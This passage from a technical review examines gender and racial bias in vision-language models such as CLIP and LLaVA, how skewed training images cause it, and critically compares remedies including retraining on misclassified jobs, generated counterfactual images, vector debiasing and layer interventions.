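R squared is the share of the variation in d that the line accounts for, so a word's skew in the training images predicts most of the variation in the model's gender associations. The pattern held for 12 CLIP models. For two versions of Stable Diffusion, the researchers measured the share of women in the generated pictures instead of d, and the fit was about as good (a correlation of 0.80).

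The correlation may look somewhat stronger than it should. Some words on the list, such as "uncle", are gendered by definition, and any competent model will associate them with the right gender. The classifier also sometimes judged gender from clothing when most of the person was hidden. If it labelled a half-hidden figure in a nurse's uniform as a woman, its labels would have contained the same stereotype that the researchers wanted to measure. Two people checked its labels on a sample of 648 images and found no men labelled as women or women labelled as men, only cases where the classifier assigned a gender that they thought was unclear. Classifier errors are therefore unlikely to explain much of the correlation.

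Between 29% and 43% of the variation remains unexplained, and replacing the straight line with a curve raised R squared by only one to three points. The researchers suspect that indirect associations play a part. If "scrubs" mostly appears with women, and "surgeon" often appears with "scrubs", a model might link surgeons with women even when most of its training pictures of surgeons show men.

The audit measures associations between words and gender, not recognition accuracy. A model could link "farmer" strongly with men and still recognise every woman on a tractor as a farmer, because the tractor is enough to identify the job. Testing whether the two are related would require measuring d for the classes in FACET and checking whether it predicts the recall gaps. The audit also can't explain why a model would recognise doctors better than coal miners, because it measures the share of women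 in each word's pictures, not the number of pictures.

### Work and race in the same data

Girrbach and colleagues also looked for themes associated with particular groups of people. They had a vision-language model write a caption for each person, broke these captions down into recurring features with a type of neural network called a sparse autoencoder, and matched the features to a list of 2,392 topics. They then scored each pairing of group and topic by its pointwise mutual information:

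PMI = log [ P(group and topic) / (P(group) × P(topic)) ]

The score is zero when a topic comes up with a group as often as chance would predict. These are some of the work-related topics among the top 20 for three groups of men, with their scores.

| Group | Topics related to work |
|---|---|
| White | Management (0.39), financial advisory service (0.38), business and finance (0.37) |
| Southeast Asian | Labour market (0.76), work and labour issues (0.70), waste management (0.66), construction and power tools (0.59) |
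| South Asian | Public relations (0.85), judge (0.70) |

If the logarithms are natural, the topic of management came up with white men about 1.5 times as often as chance would predict, and waste management came up with Southeast Asian men about 1.9 times as often. The contrast fits a familiar stereotype of who manages and who does manual work, but the association between South Asian men and "judge" doesn't. White men's highest scores were for men's health and ice hockey, not work.

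In a separate analysis, the researchers searched the original captions for 63 crime-related words, such as "thief" and "gangster". Among images whose captions contained these words, the share of men was 57% higher than in the whole dataset. The share of Black people was 51% higher, and the share of people whom the classifier labelled Middle Eastern was 206% higher. This might help explain why models sometimes choose "criminal" for a portrait when it is one of the available labels.

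The themes are less reliable than the gender results. A model wrote the captions and may have added its own stereotypes. Some features also matched the wrong topics. "Java (programming language)" scored high for Southeast Asians because of the Indonesian island, and "curling" scored high for Black women, presumably because of hair and not the sport. The racial labels are uncertain too. The classifier labelled more than half of the boxes "unclear", and two people who labelled the same sample agreed with each other only slightly more than with the classifier.

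The researchers showed that CLIP had learned the gender skew, but their results on the racial skew were inconclusive because too few images showed people of colour together with any given word. The training data may have led some models to label a man in a turban as a farmer, as Gemma 3 did, but nobody has traced that error to the training images.

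## Attempts to correct the errors

If scarce or skewed training images cause many of the errors, the direct remedy is to add better images. But retraining a model like CLIP from scratch is very expensive, so researchers usually retrain part of a model, adjust its vectors, rewrite its labels or change how it answers. Most of their tests measure the gap between women and men within a job. That gap can shrink because the model gets better at one group or worse at the other, so the effect on accuracy matters too.

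### Retraining on the jobs a classifier confuses

Dammu and colleagues decided which pictures to add by using their search for weak spots, which had turned up the lifeguard labelled "carpenter". A captioning program described the misclassified picture at the centre of each weak spot. Captions often call a person "he" or "she", so the researchers replaced the pronoun with the correct job, and another program added the location. They used the resulting description as a Google image search and as a prompt for two image generators, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion. The generators supplied scenes that a search rarely finds, such as a male nurse at a desk with a potted plant.

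The 2,144 new pictures enlarged the training set by only 3.3%. After retraining, accuracy across the 40 jobs rose from 80.1% to 84.1%. Accuracy for men rose from 81.8% to 84.5% and for women from 75.7% to 83.2%, which cut the gap from 6.1 points to 1.4. These are the five jobs that had the largest gender gaps, with accuracy before and after retraining.

| Job | Everyone | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
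| Nurse | 66.2% → 70.1% | 13.5% → 17.9% | 77.4% → 82.2% |
| Coal miner | 83.3% → 87.1% | 86.5% → 87.8% | 33.3% → 50.0% |
| Boat operator | 78.2% → 96.8% | 81.7% → 97.6% | 33.3% → 75.0% |
| Firefighter | 79.0% → 76.9% | 81.5% → 79.6% | 33.3% → 50.0% |
| Painter | 65.0% → 72.8% | 74.7% → 75.6% | 30.0% → 55.6% |

After retraining, the classifier improved on four of the five jobs, including coal miner, but it still missed more than four in five male nurses. The results for women in the other jobs are based on very few pictures. The coal miner figures before retraining imply that about 6% of the miners were women, or about six people in a class of 100.

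The gains are probably overstated, because the researchers added training pictures that resembled the test pictures the classifier had got wrong, then tested it on the same test set again. A fair test would have used photographs the researchers had not used to choose the new training pictures.

The two rounds of testing may also have used different pictures. Overall accuracy is the average of the figures for men and women, weighted by the number of pictures of each, so the published figures imply that women made up about 27% of the test pictures before retraining and 33% afterwards. Pictures without a gender label might explain the difference.

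### Generated pictures of every kind of worker

Howard and colleagues built *SocialCounterfactuals* to break the link between a job and the people who usually appear doing it. They wrote captions such as "A photo of an Asian female doctor" for 260 occupations and used Stable Diffusion to generate pictures of each occupation with every combination of six races and two genders. Because changing two words in a prompt normally changes the whole picture, they made the generator reuse much of its internal layout across each set, so that the twelve pictures differed mainly in the person. Other sets varied physical characteristics.

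The researchers generated 100 versions of each set and kept the images that passed automatic checks, about 171,000 in total. In a sample of 100 sets varying race and gender, these checks raised the share of images that matched their captions from 90.8% to 97.5%.

The researchers then trained CLIP further on 80% of the occupations and tested it on the rest. For each held-out occupation, they searched its generated pictures with a neutral caption such as "A construction worker" and looked at the top twelve. With no bias, each of the twelve combinations of race and gender would appear once on average. They measured the departure from this as

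MaxSkew = the largest value, over all groups, of log(actual share / expected share)

The average MaxSkew fell from 1.02 to 0.77. If the logarithms are natural, the most favoured group went from about 2.8 times its fair share to about 2.2 times. The improvement was smaller on real photographs, where MaxSkew fell from 0.27 to 0.22 on VISOGENDER and from 0.32 to 0.28 on PATA.

The extra training also made CLIP worse at general recognition. Its accuracy fell from 59.3% to 55.4% on ImageNet and from 83.4% to 79.7% on Caltech256, another set of object images. Howard and colleagues suggest that mixing in real pictures might reduce this drop.

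This test can't show whether CLIP recognises occupations better. Every picture in each search showed the right job, so a model that had lost the ability to tell miners from firefighters could still get a perfect score.

### Adjusting the vectors of a finished model

Another approach takes less computation because it leaves the model unchanged and edits the vectors it produces. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (Lian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) first locates gender in CLIP's vector space. GPT-5 writes several male and several female versions of a caption such as "a photo of a doctor", and the text network turns them into vectors. The difference between the average male vector and the average female vector gives a gender direction.

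Any image or caption vector then splits into a part along that direction, of length p, and a part at right angles to it. Some earlier methods deleted the first part entirely. That removes gender but also moves the vector away from its original meaning. Lian and colleagues instead keep a gender part of length α, chosen so that

α / p = [1 − αp − √((1 − α²)(1 − p²))] / [1 − √(1 − p²)]

The left side of the equation is the share of the gender part that remains. The right side is the loss of similarity to the original vector, as a share of the loss that complete deletion would cause. The equation has an exact solution, so the method needs no training and no labelled pictures. Here is its effect on a vector with p = 0.2.

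| Adjustment | Gender part left | Cosine with the original vector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 1.000 |
| Complete deletion | 0 | 0.980 |
| Compromise | 0.077 | 0.992 |

When p is small, the solution is always close to 38%, so the method keeps about 38% of the gender part and incurs about 38% of the damage.

Lian and colleagues tested this on people cropped from FACET's photographs. They kept only the 18 classes with at least 1,000 people, which included farmer, labourer, repairman and seller but not nurse or doctor. They measured accuracy by F1, which combines recall with the share of a label's uses that are correct. BLIP is another model that matches images with text.

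| Model | Average F1 | Average recall gap | Largest recall gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, larger version | 70.8 → 70.7 | 8.9 → 8.3 | 49.8 → 47.5 |
| CLIP, smaller version | 59.2 → 58.6 | 9.3 → 8.5 | 48.9 → 45.8 |
| BLIP | 68.4 → 68.4 | 8.8 → 7.3 | 48.0 → 44.7 |

The method did almost no damage, but it corrected little. In one class, the larger CLIP still recognised one gender 47.5 points better than the other. The researchers don't name the class or give separate scores for farmers or repairmen.

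The seven rival methods Lian and colleagues tried on the larger CLIP all lowered F1 more, to between 68.6 and 69.8, and four of them widened the average gap. They attribute some of these failures to training on face portraits, which transfers badly to pictures of whole bodies.

*Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) reports similarly modest gains across all 52 FACET classes. Five methods narrowed the gap in one version of CLIP from 11.6 points to between 9.9 and 10.8, while accuracy fell from 52.2% to between 50.1% and 52.1%. The paper's formula for this gap compares how often each label is chosen for two groups, a difference that can't average more than 3.8 points over 52 classes. The reported figures are therefore probably recall gaps, like those of Lian and colleagues.

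The same paper's results may help explain why the gains are small. Its own method deletes five directions that distinguish women's faces from men's. This reduced a simple classifier's accuracy at guessing gender from the vectors of face portraits from 94.7% to 67.7%, yet the FACET gap fell by only 14%. Much of the gap may therefore come from clothes, poses or tools that differ between the women and men photographed in a job. Alternatively, pictures of whole bodies may encode gender in directions that portraits don't reveal.

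### Adding detail to the labels

In *D3G*, Hickmon (2025) tried to improve the labels. Hickmon added captions that mention gender, race or age, such as "A photo of a female doctor", to CLIP's usual caption for each job, and used an image generator to illustrate them. A weighted average of the caption and image vectors then represented the job. The test used IdenProf's ten jobs.

| Detail added | Captions only | With one image per caption | With five images per caption |
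|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 95.5% | 95.9% |
| Gender | 96.5% | 96.5% | 96.8% |
| Race (seven groups) | 94.7% | 95.2% | 95.6% |
| Age | 94.8% | 95.1% | 95.5% |

Mentioning gender improved accuracy more than adding generated images did, while mentioning race or age without images slightly reduced it. Hickmon chose the weights by trying every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and keeping the one that scored best, apparently on the test pictures. One of those values gives the generated images no weight, so adding them could never lower the score.

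The best version also seems to have got only 20 more pictures right than plain CLIP. The published percentages fit a test of 1,234 pictures, although IdenProf's test set has 2,000. The figures for each job suggest that the test included about 166 doctors and 159 pilots but only 74 mechanics, 61 farmers and 51 firefighters, although IdenProf has 200 test pictures of each. Hickmon labelled the pictures with a program that estimates race, gender and age from faces, so those without a clear face probably dropped out, including many in which a worker wears a mask, bends over an engine or stands far off in a field.

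Even in this easier set, mechanics and waiters had the lowest scores. With one generated image per caption, mentioning gender raised the score for mechanics from 86.5% to 90.5% (three more correct) and for waiters from 84.3% to 87.3% (five more correct). Hickmon gives no scores by job for plain CLIP, so the full effect on these jobs is unknown.

### Correcting assistants that answer questions

*Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* compares five remedies on five open models. The researchers asked whether the person in a picture would suit an occupation, and compared the average probability of "yes" for women and men. They then counted the share of occupations with a statistically significant difference. Most of the remedies trained the model to reduce

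|p(yes) − 0.5| + |p(no) − 0.5|

which is zero when "yes" and "no" are equally likely. The table shows the averages over the five models, along with the change in score on MMBench, a general test of understanding pictures.

| Remedy | Occupations with a gender difference | Change on MMBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | |
| Written instruction not to judge by appearance | 41% | −10.9% |
| Trained prefix added to every question | 15% | −59.2% |
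| Deleting 10% of the language model's parameters | 33% | −35.4% |
| Retraining the whole language model | 29% | −24.0% |
| Training small add-on modules | 38% | −9.6% |

The trained prefix removed the most bias but ruined the models. The researchers recommend retraining the whole language model for a stronger correction, or using add-on modules for a gentler one. Retraining nearly eliminated the occupational differences in InternVL2-8B but increased bias in LLaVA-1.5-13B, which had the least to begin with.

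These figures count the occupations with a detectable difference but do not measure how large the differences are. The pictures show no job, so the test covers only unfounded guesses, where an even split between "yes" and "no" is better than a stereotype. An even split would be a fault if it also occurred with photographs of nurses at work, but the researchers measured side effects on four general benchmarks, not on IdenProf.

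Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ViD*, tried to correct assistants' gender errors without retraining. They changed the attention mechanism, which controls how much each word of an answer draws on the image and on other words, to give the image more weight. On FACET, the share of replies with the correct gender rose from 92.7% to 99.3% for LLaVA and from 89.0% to 98.1% for InstructBLIP, but fell from 91.8% to 89.0% for Shikra. Each model's accuracy on a test of whether objects were present changed by less than two points. The scoring depends only on words such as "woman" and "he", so an assistant that called a woman guard a saleswoman could still get full marks.

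### Where in the model to intervene

An assistant has dozens of layers, and changing the wrong ones to correct an error may do nothing or damage the model. In September 2026, Zhao and colleagues looked for the layers to change in the study that asked about a male nurse in a photograph of a woman nurse. They ran each model twice on the same picture, once with the correct gender in the question and once with the wrong one, and recorded each layer's activations, the numbers it passes on. They then repeated the wrong-gender run, partly replacing one layer's activations with those from the correct-gender run. The more this changed the model's leaning towards "yes", the more sensitive that layer was.

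In the smaller LLaVA-1.5, swapping the activations of the first language layer accounted for 33% of the total effect of changing the gender word. The figure rose to 59% for a middle layer and 65% for the last one. Layers that process the image stayed at about 35%. In InstructBLIP, the image layers had almost no effect when the question named an occupation, but the largest effect when it didn't. The best place to intervene may therefore depend on the question as well as the model.

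The researchers then checked whether sensitive layers were good targets. They weakened six layers of the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model, one at a time, by scaling some of each layer's weights to 70%. Before any change, the model's bias score, its average probability of answering "yes" to a question with the wrong gender, was 0.326.

| Layer | Effect of swapping activations | Change in bias score after weakening |
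|---|---|---|
| First language layer | 0.038 | +0.043 |
| Middle language layer | 0.069 | +0.003 |
| Last language layer | 0.076 | +0.182 |
| First image layer | 0.039 | +0.183 |
| Middle image layer | 0.040 | +0.160 |
| Last image layer | 0.040 | +0.161 |

The middle language layer was the second most sensitive to swapping, but weakening it had almost no effect. Zhao and colleagues report a correlation of 0.33 between the two measures, while the six pairs in the table give about −0.2. With only six layers, both figures are consistent with no relationship.

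Zhao and colleagues count a rise in the score as less bias, but by their definition a higher score means that the model answers "yes" to the wrong question more often. Weakening the image layers pushed the score to about 0.5, as one would expect of a model that can no longer process the picture properly. The researchers suspect that these changes reflect lost ability, but they ran no general test to check. Their experiment is therefore a reason not to choose layers by sensitivity alone, but it doesn't identify better layers to choose.

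### Whether the remedies help with badly recognised jobs

Retraining on confusing pictures is the only one of these remedies with accuracy reported for individual jobs before and after. It raised accuracy for nurses and painters, the two lowest-scoring of the five jobs reported, though the reuse of test pictures inflates the gains. A smaller gap between men and women did not always mean better recognition. For firefighters, the gap narrowed by more than a third, but overall accuracy fell by two points because the classifier recognised fewer men.

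The tests cover farmers, labourers, repairmen, mechanics and coal miners, but none of them measures whether a system recognises what the person is doing, so they can't show whether a remedy would help with activities such as plumbing, farming or using hand tools. They also don't compare the same job in rich and poor places.

The most relevant attempts to reduce errors on images from low-income homes concern household objects. Pouget and colleagues somewhat narrowed the recognition gap between poor and rich homes by training on images from the whole web, and Nwatu and colleagues did so by describing what objects are for. Similar changes might help models recognize work. A label such as "person repairing a water pipe" could fit a plumber in any country, whatever the tools look like.

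Dammu and colleagues' procedure does not depend on gender, so it could also target these jobs directly. Researchers could search for cases where a model confuses farmers with gardeners or plumbers with welders, and add photographs of those workers from villages and small workshops. Generated pictures would be riskier, because the generator might draw unrecognisable plumbers, and a model trained on those pictures would learn to identify plumbers incorrectly.
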